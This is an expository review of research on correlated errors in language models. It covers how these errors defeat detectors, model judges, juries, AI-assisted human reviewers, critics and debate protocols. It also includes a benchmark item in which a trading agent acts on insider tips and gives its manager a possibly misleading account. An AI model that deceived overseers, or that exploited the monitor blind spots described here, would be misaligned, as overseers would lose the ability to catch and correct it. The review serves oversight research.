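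Repeated sampling may miss a larger share of errors as models grow. In the Qwen and Llama families, Tan and colleagues found that errors that vary between samples became much rarer in larger models, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If a small model makes 30 varying errors and 10 repeated ones, and a larger one makes 10 of each, the larger model is more accurate, but the share of errors that repeated sampling is likely to miss rises from a quarter to a half.

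Darshan, A and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, found that high-agreement errors made up between 16% and 77% of all errors, depending on the model, and that the same prompt often produced a repeated error in one model and a varying one in another. They warn that comparing detection rates for the two kinds is nearly circular if agreement is used both to classify errors and to detect them. To avoid this, they also looked for warning signs within single runs of models that refine a whole answer over many steps. High-agreement errors were still harder to detect. The difference was statistically significant on all three question sets for one model, but on only one of the three for the other.

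In multiple-choice tests, models can repeat the same wrong answer very often. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which 53 graduate students put each of their assigned questions to models 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and was wrong in 36% of its high-agreement cases, although the two models were about equally accurate overall.

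Ding shuffled the options and found that some of that agreement came from a preference for certain positions in the list, not from how believable the answers were. GPT-4.1 is also an old model now, and the students ran it without asking it to reason first. When they asked GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step, the error rate in its high-agreement cases fell from 39% to 28%, so newer models that reason by default may do better.

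False claims in long answers can be harder to detect when they follow other false claims. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examined runs of consecutive false claims in answers from four small Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims in a run than for the first, and the later claims were nearly four times as common (10,900 against 2,858). As in the snowballing experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a false claim makes others that fit it more likely, so the model becomes more consistent about them. If a detector flags one claim in a biography, it therefore makes sense to check the claims that follow, even if they have low scores.

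### What confidence can and cannot show

A model's confidence can be accurate on average and still not reveal which answers are wrong. In the earlier invented set of 1,000 questions, a perfectly calibrated model would give each of the 900 default answers a confidence of 95% and each of the 100 guessed birthdays a confidence of about 0.3%. Sorting the answers by confidence would reveal the guessed birthdays, but the 45 wrong defaults would have the same 95% confidence as the 855 right ones. The overseer would know that about one default in twenty is wrong, which may be enough to decide whether to rely on the model but not to decide which defaults to check.

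Real assistants fall short of this ideal because post-training tends to make models overconfident. Simhi and colleagues measured this overconfidence on questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts but got wrong after a harmless change to the prompt. For example, one version of Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt included an instruction to be meticulously accurate.

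With everyday prompts, between 9% and 43% of such errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. These figures are conservative because Simhi and colleagues set the cut-off for high certainty where it best separated wrong answers from right ones. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. A cut-off that catches a base model's errors fairly well could therefore miss many more errors from the assistant built on it.

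Users rarely see these probabilities. They see the answer's wording and sometimes a confidence figure the model gives when asked. Ding compared such figures with other signals using GPT-4.1 mini's responses to 50 GPQA questions. Stated confidence had a correlation of 0.21 with correctness, compared with 0.31 for agreement between runs. However, only 39 of the 50 responses contained a usable confidence figure, and the sample was too small to show which signal was better.

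Kim and colleagues used two small models to retest 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors. Methods that relied on expressions of doubt in the text were best at flagging answers in which the model already admitted uncertainty, and worst at flagging errors that persisted however the researchers rephrased the question.

When the instructions allowed "I don't know", few persistent errors were left, and the models stated these firmly even though they could decline. On average, seven detectors based on uncertainty missed 50% of these persistent errors, compared with 36% of the errors that some rewording could correct. Results varied widely between detectors, so the averages are only a rough guide.

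### Signals inside the model

While a model produces an answer, its network computes numbers that represent the text so far. A probe is a small classifier that uses some of these numbers to predict whether the answer is wrong. Researchers train it on answers already labelled right or wrong. Unlike semantic entropy, a probe can therefore learn to distinguish a wrong answer the model favours from a right one, if the model's internal state differs between the two.

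A model's internal states differ to some extent when it is wrong, even if it repeats the error or is confident in it. In tests by Tan and colleagues, probes that read these states detected repeated errors better than the other single-model methods did. Simhi and colleagues found that probes also worked fairly well on confident errors about known facts, while methods based on certainty did much worse on those errors than on errors in general. Raising the share of confident errors in the probe's training examples to 65% improved the results by another 1% to 5%. Kim and colleagues found that, among uncertainty-based methods, only detectors that read internal states did better on persistent errors than on errors that rewording could correct.

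The results are much weaker for the scientist questions in TrapQA, where a model has to choose between two people with similar biographies. Hu and colleagues tested three detectors that read the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B. Even when the model had learned the deciding facts, the detectors scored only 0.573, 0.671 and 0.730. So a model may have learned that Einstein won a Nobel Prize and still wrongly choose him, without leaving a clear internal trace that these detectors can pick up.

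Probes also tend to lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. Tan and colleagues used two sets of questions. On repeated errors, their probes scored 0.75 to 0.86 when trained and tested on the same set, and 0.69 to 0.79 when tested on the other set. Users of commercial models usually can't see the internal states, so in practice the developer would have to run the probe.

A trained detector is also limited by its training labels. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it may fail on errors that human overseers cannot identify. If the people labeling the training answers mark "Edison" as correct, the probe learns to treat similar answers as correct, and its score then partly reflects plausibility. Researchers avoid this by using questions with known answers, but these may not resemble the ones overseers most need help with.

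### How often a second model repeats the mistake

A second model can expose an error only if it doesn't make the same one. The chance that it repeats a given error is

P(repeats the error) = P(second is wrong | first is wrong) × P(same answer | both are wrong)

Studies that report only one of these factors can make a second model look either much better or much worse than it is.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two large sets of multiple-choice results to measure how often models make the same mistake. On HELM, a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more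 often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

Mistakes in the answer key might explain part of this, especially for the most accurate models. Suppose the key is wrong on 4 of 100 questions, and two strong models both give the true answer to those four. The test records four identical errors. If both models also get six other questions wrong and give the same wrong answer to two of them, which is the rate expected by chance, their measured agreement is 6 out of 10, or 60%. But weak models make so many real errors that a few mistakes in the key hardly affect their figures, and nearly every pair of models agreed more often than chance, so much of the effect is probably real.

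Models also make the same errors when they have no list of options to choose from. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined Rust code that referred to things that don't exist. In that code, 55% of the non-existent modules (named parts of a package) were invented by more than one model, compared with 25% of the other non-existent items. Even 25% is far more than random invention would produce, which suggests that the models share a prior.

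In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) asked 13 models to write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts and to mark one of the four options as correct. The questions had no true answer, but other models, answering in a new conversation, chose the marked option 54% of the time. In a second version, each model first wrote a paragraph about its invented concept and then wrote the question. The models answering didn't see the paragraph, but they chose the marked option 86% of the time.

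Some of this success comes from clues in the options. In the second version, the marked option was often the longest, but always choosing the longest would have scored below 86%. The researchers tried 340 of the questions themselves and did much worse than the models. The figures show that a second model may endorse a fabrication presented as one of the choices. They don't measure how often two models would independently make up the same fact, because recognising another model's invention among four options is easier than inventing it.

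The first factor in the formula is more encouraging. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a repeated error, Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. This is compatible with the 60% on HELM because that figure leaves out every question the second model got right, while Tan's includes them. Llama was also the larger model, and the questions had no fixed options. Simhi and colleagues similarly found little overlap between the known facts that different models got wrong. If two models made equal numbers of such errors, about 17% to 28% of each model's errors would have been on questions the other also got wrong.

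The value of a second model's agreement depends on how often that model repeats the first model's errors. Suppose that 20% of the first model's answers are wrong and that the second model agrees with 90% of the right ones.

| Share of errors the second model repeats | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 2.7% |
| 60% | 14.3% |
| 90% | 20% |

In the last row, the second model endorses wrong answers as often as right ones, so its agreement is no evidence that an answer is correct. Such a rate is likely on questions with a strong shared default, such as how many legs a dog has. A low average rate of repetition, like the one Tan and colleagues found, may therefore hide a group of questions on which a second model offers no protection.

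### Votes, juries and judges

Consulting more models doesn't necessarily reveal an error, because they may all make the same one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the legal questions, but with 15 attempts at each multiple-choice question, some of those correct answers must have been lucky.

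A stricter rule, accepting only unanimous answers, gives better results. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested a panel of four models from different families. All four gave the same wrong answer on 6 of 198 GPQA questions and on none of 530 mathematics questions. The paper counts four of the six as real errors, each due to an assumption that all the models shared. In one, every model calculated 2,500 revolutions when the answer was 3,536. On these tests, the rule would have let through very few errors, but an overseer would have had to examine every question on which the panel split.

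The jury result is the best evidence here that a second opinion can be useful. Ding used the same test, GPQA, and found that nearly half of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers were wrong. The two studies used different models and rules, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the benefit of a mixed panel. But it fits the other evidence that a model repeats its own errors more often than other models make the same ones.

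Developers also use language models as judges, which see an answer and decide whether it is correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so their measure of similarity subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

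κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, two models that each get 90% of four-option questions right would agree on about 81% of them by chance. If they agree on 90%, κ is about 0.46. (The full version uses the models' probabilities for each option.)

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models also earn higher marks, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, marked 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But the small Qwen model scored lower than the Llama model on multiple-choice versions of the questions, at 41% compared with 51%.

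Goel and colleagues found, as Kim, Garg and colleagues did, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A stronger judge may therefore make fewer errors but have a larger proportion of them in common with the model it is judging.

A clearly stronger second model can still add information. Chakrabarti compared small models' probabilities with those of a stronger model, token by token. After a false claim, a small model's uncertainty halved within one token, whereas its disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. When Chakrabarti used the disagreement to adjust the smaller models' choice of words, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. This approach cannot be used on the strongest model, which is likely to be the hardest for people to oversee.

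### Evidence from outside the models

We can test whether a signal is independent of plausibility by imagining that the truth were different but the models had learned the same things. If Edison had invented the cotton gin, the ten answers in the earlier example would agree just as much, the model's confidence would be the same, and a second model with the same default would still endorse "Edison". The patent records, however, would show a different name.

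Hu and colleagues compared these kinds of signal directly on the TrapQA questions where Llama 3.1 8B knew both deciding facts. Semantic entropy scored 0.518, barely better than guessing, and two other methods based on the model's uncertainty scored 0.560 and 0.593. A check that compared the answer with both scientists' profiles scored 0.926.

The evidence check had a large advantage because the profiles contained the information needed to settle the question, and the other detectors didn't have access to them. The result, which comes from one small model, shows how much the right document helps. It doesn't show that the check is a better detection method. A simpler version of the check with the same profiles scored only 0.717, so how the software uses the evidence also matters.

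In ordinary use, someone or something has to find that document first. Kim and colleagues found that only methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of persistent errors, and even these corrected only about 20% of them. The researchers suggest that it matters whether the added material contains the missing fact.

A search can also reintroduce the model's prior if the query contains the answer being checked. Software that searches for "Edison cotton gin" may find pages that mention both and treat them as support for the claim that Edison invented it. Searching for "who invented the cotton gin" leaves Edison out of the query.

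## What shared errors do to human oversight assisted by AI

When one reviewer lets too many errors through, an organisation can add more reviewers or give the reviewer an AI assistant. The added reviewers or assistant help only to the extent that they catch errors the first reviewer would miss. An assistant can be more accurate than the reviewer and still add little if it gets the same questions wrong.

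### When more reviewers stop helping

Suppose that each reviewer misses an error 40% of the time, and that a panel accepts an answer when most of its members do. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, a panel of three misses an error with probability

3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352

or about 35% of the time, and a panel of nine misses 27%. If all the reviewers miss the same errors, the figure stays at 40% however many of them there are.

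Real panels probably fall in between. Suppose half of the errors look odd and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half look right and each reviewer misses 70% of them. Each reviewer still misses 40% of all errors.

| How reviewers miss errors | One reviewer | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independently, 40% of the time for every error | 40% | 35% | 27% |
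| Independently, but 10% for odd-looking errors and 70% for plausible ones | 40% | 41% | 45% |
| All miss the same errors | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In the middle row, nine reviewers do worse than one because a majority vote amplifies whatever most reviewers do. The panel catches nearly all the odd-looking errors but misses 90% of the plausible ones. In the earlier invented example, a single overseer caught 15% of prior-following errors, and a majority vote of nine such overseers would catch less than 1%.

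The organisation could instead reject an answer if any reviewer objects. Three reviewers would then miss 6% of the errors in the top row and 17% in the middle row, but still 40% in the bottom row. Adding reviewers would also increase false alarms. If each reviewer independently rejects 5% of correct answers, a group of three will reject 14% and a group of nine will reject 37%.

### Random and systematic errors in training labels

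Developers face the same arithmetic when they train models on human judgements. Suppose that each rater's score for an answer is its true quality, plus a bias b that all raters share, plus random noise with variance σ². The average of n scores then has a mean squared error of

b² + σ²/n

With b = 1 and σ = 2, the error is 5 for one rater, 2 for four raters and 1.04 for a hundred, because adding raters reduces the noise but not the bias.

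A model trained on many labelled examples averages over them, so it can tolerate a lot of random error. Neural networks can learn to recognise handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, provided that the correct label stays slightly more common than the most common wrong one. Twenty random labels give each of the ten digits about two, and the correct label brings the right digit to about three. But if people label most 4s as 9s, the network will learn that they are 9s, even if all the other labels are correct. Experiments by Wen and colleagues suggest that rewarding approval can make such shared errors worse.

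Shared errors can also make a body of evidence look stronger than it is. If ten safety tests each have an independent 30% chance of missing a danger, all ten will miss it about six times in a million. If they share one flaw, all ten will miss it 30% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to produce more correlated research than people do, because the agents share weights, data and training.

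### What people can correct unaided

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much people's errors overlap with a model's. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 items. Raters decided, for example, whether a household robot should refuse a task, whether an AI's message was deceptive, or which statements about a culture were true. Three people answered each item unaided, three others answered it with one kind of AI help, and another three answered it with a second kind. The most common answer in each group counted as the group's answer.

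The unaided groups were right on 62.5% of the items and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%. The groups were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items, and Sonnet was right where the groups were wrong on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have scored 78.0%.

Both were therefore wrong on 22.0% of the items, whereas independent errors would have coincided on only 13.0% (0.375 × 0.347). Shi and colleagues give a formula that turns this excess into lost corrections:

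share that people can correct = P(people right) × P(model wrong) − C

where C is the excess, here 9.0 points. With independent errors, people could have corrected Sonnet on 21.7% of the items. The overlap reduced that to 12.7%.

People were still more useful than a second model for correcting a model's errors. Their errors correlated with a model's at 0.41, while the errors of Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash correlated at 0.60. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall.

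These correlations count any two wrong answers to the same item as a shared error, even if the answers differ, so part of the overlap may only mean that some questions are hard for everyone. The researchers also left out tasks on which a screening model scored 70% or more, so people would have less to correct in ordinary use, where models are right more often. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found a smaller share, 8.9%, for GPT-5-mini on a different set of tasks.

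### How assistance changed those corrections

Shi and colleagues tested two forms of help. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a short rationale for each, and people could not see which one it preferred. In the second, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and answered the ones it was confident about, and people could edit what it had written.

| Help | Accuracy on all items | Accuracy on items the model got wrong | Change on items the model got right |
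| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% to 61.7% | 36.7% to 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% to 64.5% | 36.2% to 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, and it rose with Gemini's help. But of the roughly 1,370 items Sonnet got wrong, people answered about 500 correctly unaided and only about 280 when they saw Sonnet's candidates. With the candidates, they also answered about 190 more of the items Sonnet got right. Those gains do little for an overseer, who could have had them by accepting Sonnet's answer.

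Accuracy also fell on detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and to 84.9% with Gemini's questions. Accuracy on safe plans rose, so the drop may be partly because people became more reluctant to reject any plan.

Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records do not show that raters were assigned at random. In the robot tasks, 11 people supplied all the unaided answers, while 43 worked with Gemini's questions. The groups may have differed in skill, but a less skilled group should do worse on all kinds of items. Compared with unaided raters, those given either form of help were less accurate where the model was wrong and more accurate where it was right. The most likely explanation is that the help drew people towards the model's answers.

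The results are also harder to interpret because the researchers sorted items by the answers the models gave on their own, which could differ from the advice people saw. On two of the datasets, the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting. One of these was the set of search questions on which Sonnet's candidates lowered people's accuracy by 26.3 points.

The result most relevant to the third premise comes from lists where Sonnet's favourite was wrong and another candidate was right. People choosing from these lists picked the right candidate only 11% of the time when judging deception, and 16% of the time when judging which of two replies a user had preferred. Both tasks have two possible answers, so random guessing would have done much better. People usually chose the same candidate as Sonnet, even though they did not know which one it favoured.

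This comes close to direct evidence that the errors a model favours are also the ones people find believable. However, Sonnet wrote all the rationales and may have argued better for the answer it favoured. Showing people the candidates without rationales would test whether they found the answers themselves believable or only the arguments. The preference task also left out earlier parts of the conversation, so some of the "wrong" choices may have been reasonable.

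In one deception item, a trading agent bought shares after insider tips and told its manager that it had considered the tips but not acted directly on them. The answer key counts this as not deceptive because the message disclosed the tips, and all three unaided raters agreed. All three raters who saw Sonnet's candidates followed its top candidate and called the message deceptive, though they were less confident than the unaided raters.

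Assistance can also lead people to make different errors. Three people used Gemini's smaller questions to identify a Danish film director from clues about birth years. Each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each reached a different wrong answer. Gemini's own final answer, which they never saw, was correct.

Xu and colleagues got a somewhat better result on items where GPT-5-mini was least confident. When they showed people the model's two most likely answers with explanations, accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant on 122 test items. The help did not make people worse at correcting this model, but nearly all the measurable benefit came from people adopting its correct answers.

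### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in *Confirmation Bias* that people's own research often did not help them avoid this, even though they could find evidence that the model had ignored.

Recchia and colleagues began by reanalysing a 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a language model answered hard questions better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people had sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered from memory if they could and otherwise accepted what the model told them.

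A person who answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answer on the rest can score highly without any oversight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, scoring 55% alone. The model is right 70% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they score 40 + 0.6 × 70 = 82%, although the person has not found any fault in the model's reasoning. Once the model can correctly answer every question the person can, the pair scores no higher than the model alone.

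The transcripts don't prove that people worked this way, because harder questions probably lead to longer conversations. But the pattern was absent from questions about long stories that nobody had time to read, and people could rarely have answered those questions from memory.

In a first experiment, 192 people each discussed four two-option questions with GPT-3.5. Half also saw the model's arguments for both options. Those who did not see the arguments got 69% right, less than the 75% the model scored alone. Those who saw the arguments got 73% right, not significantly different from the model's score.

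The main experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions about surgery, contract law, evidence law and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. Half the freelancers also received six questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its answer.

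People with the suggested questions got 73% right and those without them got 74%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 got 75% right, so after roughly 16 hours of research each, people did about as well as if they had accepted all of its answers without checking them.

Doing research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even for the 12 questions it got wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Several wrote that they trusted the answer more because they had found nothing to contradict it.

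Some increase in confidence is reasonable when a search finds no contradiction. Suppose that someone is 75% sure of an answer, and that research exposes a wrong answer 30% of the time and never casts doubt on a right one. After a fruitless search, they should be 81% sure (0.75/(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7)). But their average confidence over many wrong answers should fall to 57% (0.7 × 81% + 0.3 × 0%), because confidence drops to zero whenever a search exposes the error. In the experiment, average confidence in the wrong answers rose. People must have read too much into not finding a contradiction, or interpreted what they did find in the model's favour, which is what Recchia and colleagues mean by confirmation bias.

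The participants were not specialists, and experts thought only 39% of GPT-4's suggested questions on those 12 items were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The experiment had no random errors for comparison, so it can't show whether participants would still have accepted less believable answers after researching them. Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusion to the simple methods they tested.

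### Evidence without a verdict

If seeing a verdict first biases how people read the evidence, an assistant could show the evidence and withhold the verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,918 sentences from a Google chatbot's replies to users. Its AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and judged whether each sentence was accurate. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters.

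The researchers used the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and gave people the other 280 sentences. On those, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Accuracy across all the sentences rose to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same data, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

Separate groups of raters then saw different parts of the fact-checker's output for the low-confidence sentences. Showing only the search results and quotations worked best. When the fact-checker's verdict, which these raters did not see, was right, this evidence raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, the evidence did not lower accuracy, which was 64.0% with it and 61.5% without.

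Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 85% when the fact-checker was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. A bonus for accurate answers did not remove that effect.

A quotation from a web page can help a reader even if the AI fact-checker drew the wrong conclusion from it, because the page's wording doesn't depend on the fact-checker's reasoning. A reader who sees the quotation without the fact-checker's conclusion has to decide what it implies, and may reach a different one. This protection is incomplete because the fact-checker still chose which quotations to show.

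When people judged the low-confidence sentences with this evidence and the researchers took majority votes, accuracy across the whole set reached 91.3%. In a later round, the raters had more practice and scored 82.7% unaided on the whole set, and the evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences. Showing them the verdict with the reasoning and a confidence score lowered their accuracy.

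This arrangement also leaves confident errors unreviewed. By these figures, the fact-checker made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were among the 280 sentences that people reviewed. Nobody reviewed the other 125, so even perfect reviewers could have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%. An error that follows a strong prior is likely to go unreviewed.

Shi and colleagues met this problem when trying to predict whether to use the person's answer or the model's. Across 260 combinations of datasets and methods, even the best rule for each combination scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. On unsafe household tasks, a rule based on agreement kept Sonnet's answer in 39 cases where people were right, because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer every time.

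### AI critics and debaters

An assistant can look for faults in an answer instead of helping someone reach one. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to find faults in computer code. It caught many more of the bugs that people had deliberately inserted than human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who worked from its comments caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. They deleted some of its comments and less often added their own, so they helped filter out its false alarms but did little to catch the bugs it missed.

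An AI critic can end up sharing the error it should catch. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics that reached a correct verdict had almost always redone the work themselves. In 85% to 100% of the reviews that endorsed a wrong answer, the critic had adopted the framing of the model that proposed the answer.

A shared AI critic may also make human reviewers' judgments more alike. In a small test described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The test is weak evidence because it covered only one paper, but an editor who saw the closer scores could mistake the critique's influence for agreement among four independent reviewers.

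Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, is meant to prevent this. Jain and colleagues included a simple version in which people saw the fact-checker's case for each verdict. People no longer relied too much on the fact-checker, but they were no more accurate than without help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which used questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries, reported more encouraging results for human judges and mixed results for AI judges. In one version, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

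### Debate that allows for human errors

Even a well-run debate depends on the judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explicitly assumes that human judgements reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that debates raise. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes a way to weaken this assumption.

In the theory of debate, a hard question breaks down into a tree of smaller ones, and people answer only the questions at the ends of the branches. There are far too many of these to ask them all, so the debaters choose which branches to examine. Asking a question again can correct for random mistakes, but it won't help if people always get that question wrong.

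Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions in some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. One debater, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may choose any set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ and replace the human answers to them with whatever he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when some argument for the claim survives every such set of errors.

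To see why this helps, suppose the claim is false. Bob can choose the questions that people get wrong and supply the right answers. Alice then has to win even though every answer is correct, which she can't do if the procedure is sound for judges who make no mistakes.

However, Bob can also overturn correct answers. If there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, he can overturn the answers to ten of them. A true claim that rests on a single chain of human answers will fail, because he needs to overturn only one of them. A claim supported by eleven arguments that have no question in common will survive, because he can break at most ten. Alice therefore needs independent arguments, much as a panel needs reviewers who miss different errors.

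Bob could not list his choices for an enormous number of questions, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of him before the debate and asking it about each question separately. Checking the copy on a sample from μ would show whether it overturns too many answers. But the copy would have to anticipate much of the debate, and Irving is unsure how to avoid that.

A larger unsolved problem is whether μ should be the distribution of questions that people ordinarily face or of those that trained debaters lead them to. Suppose people are wrong on 1,000 out of a million ordinary questions, or 0.1%. If the debaters learn to steer judges towards those 1,000, the judges will be wrong every time. Researchers can observe which questions the debaters raise, but would still have to assume how often people get them wrong.

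Another drawback of using ordinary questions is that so few of them might be about an advanced AI system that Bob could overturn every answer about it. The computer engineer Wei Dai made a similar objection in a comment on Irving's post. Dai imagined replacing the human judge with an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop. In a debate about one program, only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers are relevant, so Bob could overturn all of those. Alice would then lose even if her claim were true, unless she could prove it without the oracle.

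Dai also asked how anyone could set ε by experiment when many important questions have no known answer to compare with the human one. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes give more accurate answers, which would give some idea of ε if μ were known. Developers could also raise ε until debates stopped making useful progress and then lower it a little, though Irving admits this is not ideal.

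A comparison with expert teams would miss the errors that experts share with other judges. If ordinary judges are wrong on 5% of questions and the experts repeat two-fifths of those errors, the comparison will put ε at 3%. Raising ε until progress stops shows how much error the method can tolerate, which may be less than the amount people make. If debates stop being useful at an error rate of 2% and people are wrong on 5% of questions, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the tuning wouldn't reveal this.

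Later theory still needs such assumptions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler debate protocol and proves that, roughly, no other protocol can do better on any given problem without assuming more about the structure of human judgements. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a guarantee that accounts for human mistakes, but whoever uses the method must supply limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

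Repeating such checks raises the same issue as adding reviewers. If a false claim has a 20% chance of passing each check, regardless of the earlier results, it will pass all three checks less than 1% of the time. But if it passes because the person misunderstands the subject, and the same misunderstanding affects every check, it will still pass all three 20% of the time.
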